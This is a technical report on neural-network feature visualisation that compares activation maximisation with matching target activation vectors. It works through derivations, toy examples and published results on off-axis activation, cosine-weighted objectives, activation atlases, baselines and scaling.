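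To study unit 1 with a baseline of zero, we can use the targets (0, 0), (3, 0), (6, 0) and (9, 0). The nearest patches are the wall for the first target, the curtain for the second, and the awning for the last two. Stripes appear and become bolder, and little else changes. The curtain is chosen over the blanket because its distance from (3, 0) is 1, compared with 7 for the blanket. The awning is nearest to (9, 0) because the only patch with a value of 9 on unit 1 also has a lot of grass, which puts it farther from the target.

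If we sort the patches by unit 1 alone and choose one at each level, the ranking doesn't distinguish the wall from the lawn, or the curtain from the blanket. The row might be lawn, curtain, awning, zebra, with grass at both ends and none in the middle, or lawn, blanket, awning, zebra. A viewer would have to work out whether grass affects the unit.

### The argument for isolation

Matching a target vector works like a controlled experiment, which changes one variable and holds the others steady. Along a row of targets, the position on one basis vector changes while the other coordinates stay at the baseline. If the retrieved patches are close to their targets, a visible change from one end of the row to the other can be attributed to movement along that vector. The top patches for a unit don't provide this control, because they share a high value on one coordinate but may differ from an average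 patch on all the others.

Dey and colleagues therefore claim that maximisation makes it "more difficult to isolate the effect of a single basis vector". The "effect" here is how the input changes as the layer's activation moves along the vector. Measuring the vector's effect on the network's output requires interventions such as ablation.

"More difficult" is also a modest claim, since a careful viewer can often separate stripes from grass by looking at more of the top patches until an awning or a striped shirt turns up. This stops working when stripes and grass nearly always occur together in the patches that strongly activate unit 1. Patches with moderate stripes and little grass might then help, and the matching objective selects for these.

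Defenders of synthesis by maximisation point out that it can remove the meadow, but it doesn't hold the activations of the layer's other units steady. This needn't concern someone who wants to know which pixels drive a unit. It matters more to someone trying to tell the unit apart from its neighbours, since several units could have nearly the same maximal image but respond differently to other images.

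Matching also provides a sequence from low to high values, but so do the photographs from a unit's whole range of activations that researchers who favour maximisation often show. The full-vector distance adds control over the other coordinates at each level. A single nearest patch for one high target would provide that control without the sequence. The case for matching is strongest when a row has both, because the viewer can then compare otherwise similar images and see whether a property changes steadily or only appears near the end.

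The argument applies especially to principal components. A component combines many units, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, so people have no obvious expectation of what it should look like. An image of its maximum could show a striking object without revealing which feature of the object distinguishes the component. An image at the mean gives a reference point, and images at negative values show what the component contrasts. In the 2020 tests, edges changed from dark-light to light-dark along one direction in InceptionV1's first layer. Either end alone would have looked like an ordinary edge detector.

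The support for matching a target vector comes mainly from the form of the objectives, because activity at right angles to a direction adds to the distance from the target but leaves the inner product unchanged. The main measurements in the 2025 paper compare principal components with units, not one objective with the other. Explained variance and ablation involve no images, and the study with human participants compares rows of pictures for the two bases. A reader could accept all three results and still prefer to visualise principal components by maximisation.

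### Matching direction without length

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) retrieve patches by cosine similarity, the criterion that Dey and colleagues dropped, to explain why a network predicts a particular class. They take up to 60 images that the network assigns to the class, keep the activations at positions that contributed to the prediction, and weight them by the size of that contribution. NMF then reduces these activations to six vectors. For each vector, they search 50,000 ImageNet validation images for the most similar activations and display the eight best crops.

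This method needs neither a baseline nor a series of values, and it still favours crops with little off-axis activity. In the invented layer, the awning has a cosine similarity of 1 with unit 1's axis, compared with about 0.75 for the zebra. However, the method ignores activation strength. A nearly blank patch with activations (0.1, 0) would tie with the awning, even though the awning is clearly closer to a target of (6, 0) by Euclidean distance.

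The crops are 32 pixels wide for one intermediate layer and 74 for the last convolutional layer. These widths follow from the spacing of positions in the layer, but the receptive fields in such deep networks are much wider, so some of what produced an activation may lie outside the crop.

Herdt and Otero Baguer tested whether the crops contain enough for the network to predict the intended class. They stacked the best crop for each of the six vectors into a single image and gave it to the network. With the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, the network predicted the intended class for 94.1% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some crops came from images of that class, which makes the task easier. When they repeated the test using only images that the network had assigned to other classes, the figure was 71.0%. In one case, the network predicted "basketball" from crops of pictures it had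 labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball.

That is good evidence that the retrieved crops contain patterns the network uses, although the choice of layer matters a lot. With the intermediate layer, the success rate was 56.3% when any image could supply the crops and 30.0% under the stricter rule. The test also doesn't show that cosine similarity is the best way to choose crops. Ranking by inner product would tend to select crops with stronger activations, which might make the network favour the class even more but show each vector less in isolation.

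Another limit is that the target vector may not be specific to its class. The crops for Alaskan malamutes gave an average probability of only 0.14 for "Alaskan malamute", compared with 0.37 for "Eskimo dog" and 0.16 for "Siberian husky". Herdt and Otero Baguer describe the result as an explanation of a more generic dog. When they instead chose vectors that separated malamutes from huskies, the probability for malamute rose to 0.50. They retrieved the crops the same way both times, so the improvement came from choosing better directions to match.

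## How each objective treats the other directions

How well matching isolates a direction compared with maximisation depends on how each score counts off-axis activation, the part of an activation vector that does not lie along the direction being studied. The short derivations below make this difference exact. They and the numerical examples were worked out for this report, except for results credited to a named paper.

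### Splitting the distance

Let $a = \Phi(x)$ be an image's activation vector, $m$ the baseline, and $v$ the direction, scaled to length one. The target is $m + tv$, so $t$ is now a single number: how far along the direction the target lies. The image's own position along the direction, measured from the baseline, is

$$s = v \cdot (a - m),$$

and the rest of its activation vector is the off-axis activation

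$$r = (a - m) - s\,v.$$

These two parts are at right angles, because $v \cdot r = s - s\,(v \cdot v) = 0$. The gap between the image and the target is $(s - t)\,v + r$, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\lVert a - (m + tv) \rVert^2 = (s - t)^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the error along $v$, and the second measures the off-axis activation. An image with the right value along $v$ but an off-axis activation of length 5 scores the same as an image with no off-axis activation whose value along $v$ is 5 too high or too low.

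Maximisation ranks images by $v \cdot a$, which equals $s$ plus the constant $v \cdot m$, so the baseline doesn't affect the ranking. Because $r$ doesn't appear in this score, off-axis activation doesn't affect the ranking either, however large it is.

When the direction is a single unit, $r$ lists how far every other unit is from its baseline value. When it is a principal component, moving along it changes many units at once in fixed proportions, and only departures from those proportions count as off-axis.

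### Distant targets

Multiplying out the squared distance in a different way shows how the objectives are related:

$$\lVert a - m - tv \rVert^2 = \lVert a - m \rVert^2 - 2ts + t^2.$$

The last term is the same for every image, and dividing by $2t$ doesn't change the order of the images if $t$ is positive. Ranking images from nearest to farthest is therefore the same as ranking them from highest to lowest by

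$$s - \frac{\lVert a - m \rVert^2}{2t}.$$

This is maximisation with a penalty on the total length of the activation vector, measured from the baseline. The penalty shrinks as $t$ grows. In a finite collection of patches, the highest value of $s$ exceeds the next highest by a fixed amount, so when $t$ is large enough, matching picks the same patch as maximisation. If several patches share the highest value, matching picks the one with the least off-axis activation.

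Synthesis searches an unlimited set of images, so there may be no value of $t$ at which the two results coincide. But if $a^*$ is the activation vector of the maximising image, the best match falls short of the maximum along $v$ by at most $\lVert a^* - m \rVert^2 / 2t$, and this bound also shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows.

*Feature Visualization* lists DeepDream among its objectives. DeepDream searches for images that excite a layer as a whole by maximising the sum of the squares of all its activations. With a baseline of zero, matching penalises the same kind of sum.

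### Two patches of a dog

Suppose a layer has two units and the baseline is zero. The first unit is the one under study, and the second responds to grass. Patch P shows a dog's face on grass and has unit values (10, 9). Patch Q shows a snout on a plain background and has unit values (8, 1).

Maximisation picks P, because 10 is greater than 8. Matching depends on the target:

| Target value $t$ | Distance of P | Distance of Q | Nearest patch |
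|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 10.30 | 3.16 | Q |
| 10 | 9.00 | 2.24 | Q |
| 20 | 13.45 | 12.04 | Q |
| 29 | 21.02 | 21.02 | Tie |
| 40 | 31.32 | 32.02 | P |

The switch happens where the penalised scores are equal:

$$t = \frac{\lVert a_P \rVert^2 - \lVert a_Q \rVert^2}{2\,(s_P - s_Q)} = \frac{181 - 65}{2 \times 2} = 29.$$

A researcher is unlikely to choose a target that far out. Dey and colleagues end each row at the highest value observed along the direction, which is 10 if P is the strongest patch in the collection. The two objectives can therefore give different results all the way to the end of the row in this kind of display.

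If most of the other top patches also show dogs on lawns, a viewer of P could easily conclude that the unit detects grass. Q prevents that mistake but could lead to another. It is presented as the picture for a value of 10, but its actual value is 8. The unit may respond to whole faces, with the missing 2 coming from the eyes and ears, which Q doesn't show. Someone who saw only Q would then mistake the unit for a snout detector.

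A matched picture should therefore come with the value it achieved and preferably the length of its off-axis activation. For Q these are 8 and 1. The distance alone is not enough, because a patch with the full value of 10 and an off-axis activation of 2.24 would have the same distance as Q, 2.24, and so would one with a value of 7.76 and no off-axis activation.

When the target is at the highest observed value, the maximising patch is $\lVert r_P \rVert$ away from it. The nearest patch can't be farther away than that, so its value is at most $\lVert r_P \rVert$ below the maximum. In the example, this guarantees only that the value is at least 1. The guarantee is weakest when the maximising patch has a lot of off-axis activation, which is also when the choice of objective matters most.

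Images synthesised by maximisation need the same label. Zhu and Cangelosi note that gradient ascent requires a learning rate and a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of updates. Two images of the same unit could differ only because one search got further. A distance-minimising search has a known best score, a distance of zero, even if it rarely reaches it.

### The baseline and the scale

Matching selected Q at $t = 10$ partly because the baseline was zero. Suppose the researcher instead uses the average patch in the collection as the baseline, and its unit values are (2, 5). The target with a value of 10 on the first unit is then (10, 5). P is 4 away from this target and Q is 4.47 away, so matching selects P. The grass values of P and Q are equally far from the average, with P's above it and Q's below.

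Unlike activation maximisation, distance minimisation requires the researcher to choose a baseline for the other units. Zero on the grass unit corresponds to a picture with no grass, and 5 corresponds to a typical amount. Either baseline is reasonable, but "holding the other units steady" means something different in each case, so a viewer needs to know which one the researcher chose.

The distance also gives a difference of 1 the same weight on every unit, even if the units vary by very different amounts. Suppose the first unit typically varies by 2 and the grass unit by 10. Dividing each unit's values by its typical variation, with the baseline back at zero, turns P into (5, 0.9), Q into (4, 0.1) and the target into (5, 0). P is then 0.9 from the target and Q about 1.0, so P again ranks first. P's grass value of 9 is slightly less than the grass unit's typical variation, while Q's shortfall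 of 2 on the first unit equals that unit's typical variation.

The penalty and the value along $v$ are terms in the same sum, so a rescaling that changes how much the other directions count can also change how far the match's value along $v$ falls below the maximum. Rescaling would matter less if the penalty only broke ties between patches with similar values of $s$.

### A unit with two meanings

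For a polysemantic unit, the penalty on off-axis activation can hide one of the unit's meanings. Suppose unit 1 responds to both cats and vehicles, as unit 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer does, while unit 2 responds to fur and unit 3 to wheels. The collection contains five patches:

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 (fur) | Unit 3 (wheels) | Distance from (10, 0, 0) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red car | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7.00 |
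| Tabby cat | 9 | 2 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Parked van | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6.32 |
| White cat | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Kitten | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4.47 |

The three patches with the highest values on unit 1 are the car, the tabby and the van, so a viewer sees both meanings. The three patches nearest to the target are all cats for every $t$ from 0 to 10, so choosing a lower target doesn't bring in the vehicles. The vehicles activate unit 1 as strongly as the cats do, but they always activate the wheel unit too, which puts them far from the axis.

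Someone looking at the row of cats might conclude that unit 1 is a cat detector. Such a consistent result is worse than a confusing one, because nothing in the row shows that anything is missing. Maximisation can also leave out what matters. A single top image would show only the car, and if the vehicles had values around 5, the top three images would also all be cats.

One solution is to sort the patches by their off-axis activation instead of penalising it. Among the patches that strongly activate unit 1, the vehicles also activate unit 3 strongly and the cats also activate unit 2 moderately, so grouping the patches by $r$ would separate the two meanings.

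The preference for a quiet layer may also affect the low end of a row. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied how the layer below contributes to a unit's value. For unit 379, a curve detector in InceptionV1, they found two very different kinds of patch with values near zero. Some were plain colour and neither excited nor inhibited the unit. Others contained one curve at the unit's preferred orientation and another at an opposing orientation, whose contributions cancelled out.

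A target near zero would presumably favour the plain patches, because the curves in the others are likely to activate other units in the same layer. The row would then be easy to read, starting with a plain patch and ending with a curve, but it wouldn't show that opposing curves can cancel a preferred one. Hamblin and colleagues regard that kind of cancellation as the reason a unit has negative weights.

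### Two pixels shared by two units

When a researcher synthesises an image, off-axis activation appears because units share pixels. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of unit $i$, which lists how much each pixel affects it. If the search moves the image by a small step $\epsilon g_1$ to raise unit 1, unit 2 changes by about

$$\epsilon\; g_1 \cdot g_2.$$

Unit 2 therefore rises too whenever the same changes to the pixels tend to raise both units.

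An image with two pixels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, illustrates the consequences. Zero is mid-grey, and negative values are darker. Suppose unit 1 computes $2p_1 + p_2$ and unit 2 computes $p_1 + 2p_2$. Maximising unit 1 from a grey image brightens $p_1$ twice as much as $p_2$. When unit 1 reaches 10, the image is (4, 2) and unit 2 has reached 8.

Matching the target (10, 0) gives a different image, approximately (6.7, −3.3), which puts unit 1 at 10 and unit 2 at zero. The second pixel is now dark, although unit 1 responds positively to brightness there. It is dark only because that keeps unit 2 at zero. The dark pixel alone lowers unit 1 by 3.3, so the first pixel has to be brighter to compensate.

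This complicates the argument for isolation. The matched image shows the contrast between the pixels, which distinguishes unit 1 from unit 2, whereas the maximised image shows brightness in both pixels, which drives unit 1. *Zoom In* argues that everything in an optimised image is there because it made the unit fire. This is true of the maximised image, at least in this simple case without a regulariser, but not of the matched one.

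Which image is more useful depends on the question. The dark pixel would mislead a researcher who wants to predict whether unit 1 will respond to a new picture. But if the researcher already knows that the two units respond to similar things and wants to know how they differ, the image with two bright pixels would help little.

### Weights that count against an object

The distinction between weights and destinations also matters when some of the numbers are negative. Mahendran and Vedaldi used maximisation to visualise five object detectors based on HOG's edge orientations. In each detector's template, a positive weight means that an edge of a certain orientation and position is evidence for the object, and a negative weight means that it is evidence against it.

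HOGgle, the earlier inversion method, looks for an image whose features match the template. It first replaces all the negative weights with zero. An edge that counts against a bicycle is then treated the same as an irrelevant edge, and matching the template means leaving both out. Maximising the detector's score keeps the difference, because unfavourable edges lower the score while irrelevant edges can appear without affecting it.

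Mahendran and Vedaldi's images also showed finer details than HOGgle's, such as a bicycle wheel and the top of a bottle. That improvement may partly come from their more accurate search, but the argument about negative weights doesn't depend on it. A detector's weights describe what counts for and against a detection, so using them as target feature values changes their meaning.

Principal components have negative entries too, but targets taken before the nonlinearity can keep them.

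### Scores based on angle

With a baseline of zero, cosine similarity equals

$$\cos\theta = \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation vector and the direction. The score depends on the size of $r$ relative to $s$. An off-axis activation of 1 is a minor flaw in a patch with a value of 8 and a serious one in a patch with a value of 1, while a squared distance adds the same amount in both cases.

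*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* combines the two ideas by multiplying the inner product by a power of the cosine:

$$\frac{(a \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert)^n} = (a \cdot v)\cos^n\theta.$$

With $n = 0$ this is ordinary maximisation. As $n$ increases, the angle matters more, and for very large $n$ the ranking is almost the same as for cosine similarity alone. (An even $n+1$ could also reward an inner product that is negative, so the comparison applies to positive values.)

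The two dog patches show what happens in between, along with a third patch, R, that shows a very faint snout and has unit values (1, 0):

| Score | P (10, 9) | Q (8, 1) | R (1, 0) | Chosen patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Inner product | 10 | 8 | 1 | P |
| Inner product × cosine | 7.43 | 7.94 | 1 | Q |
| Inner product × cosine² | 5.52 | 7.88 | 1 | Q |
| Cosine alone | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1 | R |
| Distance from (10, 0), lower is better | 9 | 2.24 | 9 | Q |

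Plain maximisation gives P a high score despite the grass, and cosine similarity gives R a high score although R hardly activates the unit. The combined scores are high for neither. The exact power $n$ matters fairly little here, since Q scores higher than R until $n$ reaches 269.

The combined score still differs from matching because it keeps rising as the response gets stronger. Doubling all of a patch's activations leaves the angle unchanged and doubles the score, so a patch with values (16, 2) would beat Q for every $n$. Matching to a target of 10 would penalise that patch for overshooting. Maximising the combined score favours the strongest response among images whose activations point in roughly the right direction, which is close to what many people want from a visualisation. However, it can't produce a row of images from weak to strong, because it has no setting for the desired strength.

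Researchers have raised the cosine to different powers. *CRAFT* (2022), a method that finds concepts by factorising a layer's activations, uses $n = 1$ and subtracts a regulariser. It shows the resulting images beside the photograph segments that most strongly express each concept and reports that the images reflect the same concepts. Because this comparison is by eye, it provides little evidence about whether $n = 1$ works better than $n = 0$. Hamblin and colleagues leave $n$ unspecified in their formula and explain that they include the cosine because it encourages the image's activation vector to point the same way as the chosen vector.

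*The Mind's Eye (2021)* adds the two objectives instead of multiplying them. It maximises an inner product while minimising the distance to a set of target activations. It obtains the targets by reducing a layer's activations to two dimensions, clustering them, and taking the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre. Examples closer to the centre contribute more to the target.

Adding the objectives may do less than it seems to. Suppose the score is $v \cdot a - \beta \lVert a - c \rVert^2$, where $c$ is the target and $\beta$ sets the weight of the distance. Completing the square gives

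$$v \cdot a - \beta \lVert a - c \rVert^2 = -\beta\, \Big\lVert a - \Big(c + \frac{v}{2\beta}\Big) \Big\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

If both terms use the same activations and the distance is squared, their sum is another matching objective with the target moved further along $v$. A small $\beta$ moves the target a long way, so the sum behaves like maximisation, as shown earlier for distant targets.

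### Activation atlases

The cosine factor is most useful when $v$ mixes many units, which is how activation atlases use it. Carter and colleagues started with a million activation vectors, sampled in a way that Dey and colleagues later copied. They used a program called UMAP to arrange the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones are close together. They then divided the map into grid cells and averaged the vectors in each cell. Finally, they synthesised an image for each average, so the viewer sees a few hundred or thousand small pictures instead of a million points.

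Plain maximisation can favour an image that lacks the mixture such an average represents. Suppose a cell's average has the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, where the first unit responds to sand and the second to water. An image of open sea with values (0, 10) has an inner product of 8 with $v$. An image of a beach with values (4.2, 5.6) has an inner product of 7, so maximisation ranks the sea higher even though the beach has sand and water in the same proportions as the average. Multiplying by the cosine lowers the sea's score to 6.4 and leaves the beach's at 7, because the beach lies along $v$.

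In a real atlas, sand and water appear as separate concepts in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, and both support the class "sandbar". In the later layer mixed5b, they seem to have merged into one. In layer mixed4d, the activations that support the class "fireboat" include windows, cranes and water, but the windows on their own support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat". What a window direction contributes to the network's decision depends on what else is active, and a target that requires everything else to stay at the baseline would leave out this dependence.

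Carter and colleagues call the process feature inversion and describe it as creating an idealised image of what would produce a particular activation vector. The objective is less strict than this description, because the length of $v$ does not affect the result. A cell with a weak average activation can therefore look as vivid as one with a strong average.

They also found that whitening the activation space improved the images, though they did not fully understand why. Whitening removes correlations between units and rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. The earlier calculation with typical variations of 2 and 10 is a simplified version of this. In a whitened space, the angle depends on how unusual an activation is for the layer, so a unit that varies a lot no longer dominates the result.

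An atlas doesn't vary one direction at a time either. Carter and colleagues traced smooth paths across the flat map, such as one from few fruits to many, but they warn that they don't know how these paths run through the original activation space. Neighbouring pictures on a path could therefore differ in many units at once.

### What a maximised image does to the whole layer

The amounts of off-axis activation given so far were invented. Reinbold and Westermann (2020) measured off-axis activation in a real network in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*. They observed that an image optimised for a given vector generally doesn't produce that vector when passed through the network, and asked whether the vector could still be recovered from the image.

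Their main experiment used the 512 channels of GoogLeNet's inception4c layer. They chose 300 directions, made up of 150 single channels and 150 random mixtures with no negative entries. The mixtures ranged from a few dominant channels to many roughly equal ones. For each direction, they synthesised an image using the combined score with $n = 2$, running 3,000 steps of one standard optimisation method and then up to 500 of another to get as close as possible to a peak. To get one number per channel, they averaged the largest activations from each 3 by 3 window of positions.

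The angle between the chosen direction and the activations the image produced was about 45 degrees, with a large spread. At 45 degrees, $\lVert r \rVert$ equals $s$, so the off-axis activation is as long as the activation along the direction. Patch P, which has nearly equal values for the dog and the grass, has an angle of 42 degrees.

The comparison with P is limited because P has only one other unit, so all its off-axis activation is grass. In a layer with 512 channels, off-axis activation of the same length could be spread over 511 other channels, each with about 4% of the studied channel's value. An angle of 45 degrees can therefore mean that one other channel is strongly active or that hundreds are weakly active, and only the first case would clearly mislead a viewer.

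This score already penalised off-axis activation. Reinbold and Westermann say that a higher power brings the response closer to the chosen direction, so plain maximisation would presumably leave a larger angle, though their figure doesn't measure this directly. The figure also doesn't show that matching would do better, since there may be no image that brings the network's response much closer to some of these directions.

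They then tried to recover each direction from its image. At a peak of the score, a small change to any pixel makes almost no difference, so they looked for the direction for which this was most nearly true:

$$\hat v = \arg\min_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \Big\lVert v^\top \Big(I - \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat a\,\hat a^\top\Big) J \Big\rVert.$$

Here $\hat a$ is the image's activation vector scaled to length one, $J$ is the table of how much each pixel affects each channel, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The recovered directions were only about 10 degrees from the originals, with very few outliers. The image's activations and gradients together were a good guide to what it depicted, although the activations alone had been a poor one.

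As a check, they optimised each image for another 500 steps, using different directions, and measured how much it changed. Almost all the images changed little with the recovered direction. The images changed clearly more when the direction was their own activation vector, in many cases about as much as with a random direction.

Reinbold and Westermann argue that a picture represents only the units whose activation has reached its peak. A picture of stripes might activate a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. They argue that it represents only the stripe detector, because replacing the stripes with crosses would activate the cross detector more, while nothing would activate the stripe detector more. This view supports maximisation, because it implies that off-axis activation doesn't make a maximised image any less specific to its unit. A viewer can't tell from the picture alone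 which units have reached their peak, since the evidence is in the gradients.

The method works much less well for plain maximisation, which omits the cosine factor ($n = 0$). In the GoogLeNet layer, recovery began to deteriorate at 96 channels, and beyond 256 most of the recovered directions were perpendicular to the correct ones. In a block of DenseNet, another image classifier, recovery was still useful with 160 channels, but with more than 288 of the 342 available, almost all the angular errors were between 70 and 90 degrees.

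One explanation is that without a penalty on off-axis activation, an image can be nearly flat for many directions at once, so the direction that produced it can't be identified from the image. However, a direction can be flat without being at a peak. In a version of DenseNet trained without images from one of its ten classes, the output for that class was flat for every image. Reinbold and Westermann could exclude such directions in the small output layer, but not in the wider layers, where the errors were too scattered.

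The experiments also left out the random transformations that most researchers use to suppress noise. Searching over Fourier coefficients instead of pixels made the images look different but didn't affect how well the method recovered their directions. The number of channels mattered much more. In a network that sharpens low-resolution images of 3D surfaces, whose studied layer had 64 channels, the error was at most 5 degrees with the cosine factor and below 20 degrees without it.

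## When matching a target fails to isolate one direction

The number of channels also affects target matching. The off-axis penalty is a single squared term in a layer of two units, but in a layer of 4,096 units it is a sum of 4,095 squared terms, which can easily outweigh the error along the direction under study.

### When the other units dominate the distance

Suppose the activations in a layer of 4,096 units vary independently from patch to patch, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. (This calculation and the other worked examples below are this text's own, except where they name a source.) The target has a value of 3 on unit 1 and 0 on every other unit, so a patch's squared distance from it is

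$$D = (s-3)^2 + \sum_{j=2}^{4096} r_j^2.$$

A patch with $s = 3$ scores 9 better than one with $s = 0$. But the sum of the other squares has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 4095} \approx 90$, so the ranking depends mostly on how close the other units' activations are to zero.

The correlation between $s$ and closeness, $-D$, puts a number on this. A normal variable with mean 0 is uncorrelated with its own square, so only the $-6s$ in the expanded first term contributes to the covariance:

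$$\text{corr}(s, -D) = \frac{6}{\sqrt{2 + 36 + 2 \times 4095}} = \frac{6}{\sqrt{8228}} \approx 0.07.$$

The nearest of a million patches would have an expected value of about 0.3 on unit 1, where the target is 3, and its value would be negative more than a third of the time. It would be about 61 away from the target, compared with 64 for an average patch. Dey and colleagues end each row at the highest observed value, which would be about 4.9 in a million patches. Raising the target to 4.9 would increase the nearest patch's expected value only to about 0.5.

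Now give the direction under study a variance of 400, which is 8.9% of the total, and set $t = 60$, again three standard deviations from the mean. The correlation rises to

$$\frac{2 \times 60 \times 400}{20\,\sqrt{6{,}088{,}190}} \approx 0.97,$$

and the nearest of a million patches has a value of about 58. This is practically the highest correlation possible at three standard deviations, because the distance also penalises patches that overshoot. Even a direction with 0.5% of the total variance would reach 0.78.

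Even with the right value, the nearest patch may not isolate the direction. In the second example, its off-axis activation has length 61.5, compared with 64 for an average patch. A million patches are far too few to include one in which thousands of independent units all have activations near zero.

### Variance in a real layer

Real activations are correlated, so neither example describes an actual layer. Dey and colleagues found that it takes 42 principal components or 2,782 units to account for 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which also has 4,096 units. Each of those components accounts for an average of 1.9% of the variance and each of those units for 0.03%, so the leading components are closer to the second example and the units to the first.

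In a rough model, the correlations make the other directions outweigh the studied one much less than they did with 4,096 equal directions. The distributions are still normal, but 42 components share 80% of the variance equally and the other 4,054 share the rest. For a target three standard deviations out along a leading component, the nearest of a million patches reaches about two-thirds of that distance, and the off-axis part of its activation vector is about a third shorter than average, because only 41 of the other directions vary much.

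For a typical unit, however, the same correlations make matching less effective. With a target of 3, the nearest patch has an expected value of only about 0.04. Most of the unit's variation comes from components that it shares with many other units, so a patch that raises this unit also raises those, which the target rules out. These numbers aren't estimates for AlexNet, because variance in a real layer falls off gradually and its activations aren't normally distributed. But they do suggest that matching suits leading principal components much better than units.

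In the ablation test by Dey and colleagues, removing the leading components from most AlexNet layers did more damage than removing the highest-variance units. The directions that matching can display best therefore tend to be ones the network relies on, which makes this trade more reasonable. However, a low-variance direction could still matter a great deal for a few classes, and matching would display it badly.

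### Changing how much the other directions count

An obvious repair is to give the off-axis term less weight:

$$(s-t)^2 + \beta \lVert r \rVert^2.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary squared distance, and with $\beta = 0$ it depends only on the value along the direction. In the layer of 4,096 equal units, $\beta = 1/400$ has the same effect on the ranking as the larger variance in the second example. The nearest of a million patches then has a value of about 2.9.

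A researcher could also avoid choosing $\beta$ by keeping only the patches with roughly the right value and then picking the one with the least off-axis activation. About 890 of the million patches would have values between 2.9 and 3.1, and the lowest off-axis activation among them would be about 62. The patch that ordinary matching selects has an off-axis activation of 61, so in this example ordinary matching loses nearly all of the studied value while reducing off-axis activation by only about 1.

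Whitening is riskier, even though it improved the images in activation atlases. It gives every direction the same variance, which in a layer with 4,096 dimensions recreates the first example, and the other directions together now outweigh the leading components as well. Directions that hardly varied before whitening, perhaps because they carry little but noise, count as much as any other.

Restricting the distance to a subspace avoids this. If the researcher keeps only the 42 leading components and whitens them, the patch nearest to a target of 3 along one of them has a value of about 2 on that component. Its off-axis activation within the subspace is about 3.6, compared with 6.4 for an average patch. However, activity in the other 4,054 directions is unconstrained. The result also depends on the choice of subspace, so viewers need to know which one was used.

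At a minimum, the researcher can report the residual, which is the difference between the patch's activation vector and the target. In a wide layer, the residual's length means little without a comparison. If the average residual is 64, for example, a patch with a residual of 61 is only slightly closer to the target than average.

Some tasks tolerate a larger residual than others. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, more and more coarsely, and gave them to a simple predictor with fixed weights. Classification and segmentation were essentially unaffected until the rounded activations captured only about 80% of the original variance. Depth estimation required about 90%. The nearest patch in the first example leaves a residual of about 90% of a typical patch's variance, far outside either limit.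 This comparison is loose because rounding scatters small errors over the whole vector, whereas a patch's residual may represent something coherent, such as a meadow.

### Targets that no image reaches

There can also be targets that no image can match. Suppose two units compute the same function, so every image gives them equal values. If the target is (10, 0), the closest possible activation vector is (5, 5), which gives the first unit only half its intended value. With $k$ identical units and a target of 10 for one and 0 for the rest, the closest match gives each unit a value of $10/k$. Maximisation avoids this problem because it allows the activations of identical units to increase together.

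The baseline, the mean activation vector, may be a state that no image can produce. In a layer where most activations are zero for any one image, the mean has small positive values on nearly every unit. Yet this vector is in the middle of each row for a principal component.

The synthesis method that Dey and colleagues used in 2020 also requires the same activation vector at every position in the layer, and they claim only that the image "approximately reproduces" that vector. A texture can come close because it looks much the same everywhere, but a dog's nose is harder. Its vector may depend on eyes at a certain distance from the nose, and those eyes can't be in the right place for every position at once.

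One reply is to choose targets that real activations approach. Instead of moving one unit and holding the rest at the baseline, the target can be the average activation vector of all patches with value $c$ along $v$. If the activations are jointly normal, this average is

$$t(c) = m + c\,\frac{\Sigma v}{v^\top \Sigma v},$$

where $m$ is the mean vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of units varies together. For the two identical units with a mean of zero, the target for a value of 10 becomes (10, 10), which an image can reach.

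That target moves the other units as they usually move when the studied unit does, instead of holding them steady, so it gives a realistic state but no longer isolates the unit. Principal components avoid this trade-off. When $v$ is a principal component, $\Sigma v$ is a multiple of $v$, so the formula returns the original target $m + c\,v$. However, real activations may not be normal, and the average of several very different patches may look like none of them.

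### Choices the network does not settle

Matching also depends on the baseline and scale of each unit, as the two dog patches showed. The dependence on scale is a problem because researchers can rescale a unit without changing the network's output for any image. For example, if a unit's final step replaces negative values with zero, they can divide all its incoming weights and its constant term by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10.

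Doing this to the grass unit changes patch P from (10, 9) to (10, 0.9) and patch Q from (8, 1) to (8, 0.1). With the target at (10, 0), the nearest patch changes from Q to P, whereas maximising unit 1 selects P both times. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore give different matched images for the same unit, and there is no way to tell from their behaviour which image is right.

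Maximisation is unaffected by the scale of the units only when it targets a single unit. If the direction mixes several units, rescaling one of them changes the inner product. Principal components also depend on scale, because a unit with ten times the spread has a hundred times the variance, so the leading components lie closer to its axis.

Standardising every unit removes the arbitrary scale, but it makes the result depend on the image collection. Using the mean as the baseline does too, because the grass unit has a higher average in a collection with more outdoor photographs. A researcher can probably do no better than repeat the search with a different baseline and a different scale. If a patch stays near the top each time, its high rank doesn't depend on either choice.

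### Reading a feature and writing it

So far we have used a single vector $v$ both to measure how strongly a patch expresses a feature, through $v \cdot \Phi(x)$, and to describe how the activation vector changes when the feature gets stronger, through $m + t\,v$. One vector can do both if the feature directions are perpendicular, but in general a feature needs one vector for measuring it (reading) and another for changing its strength (writing).

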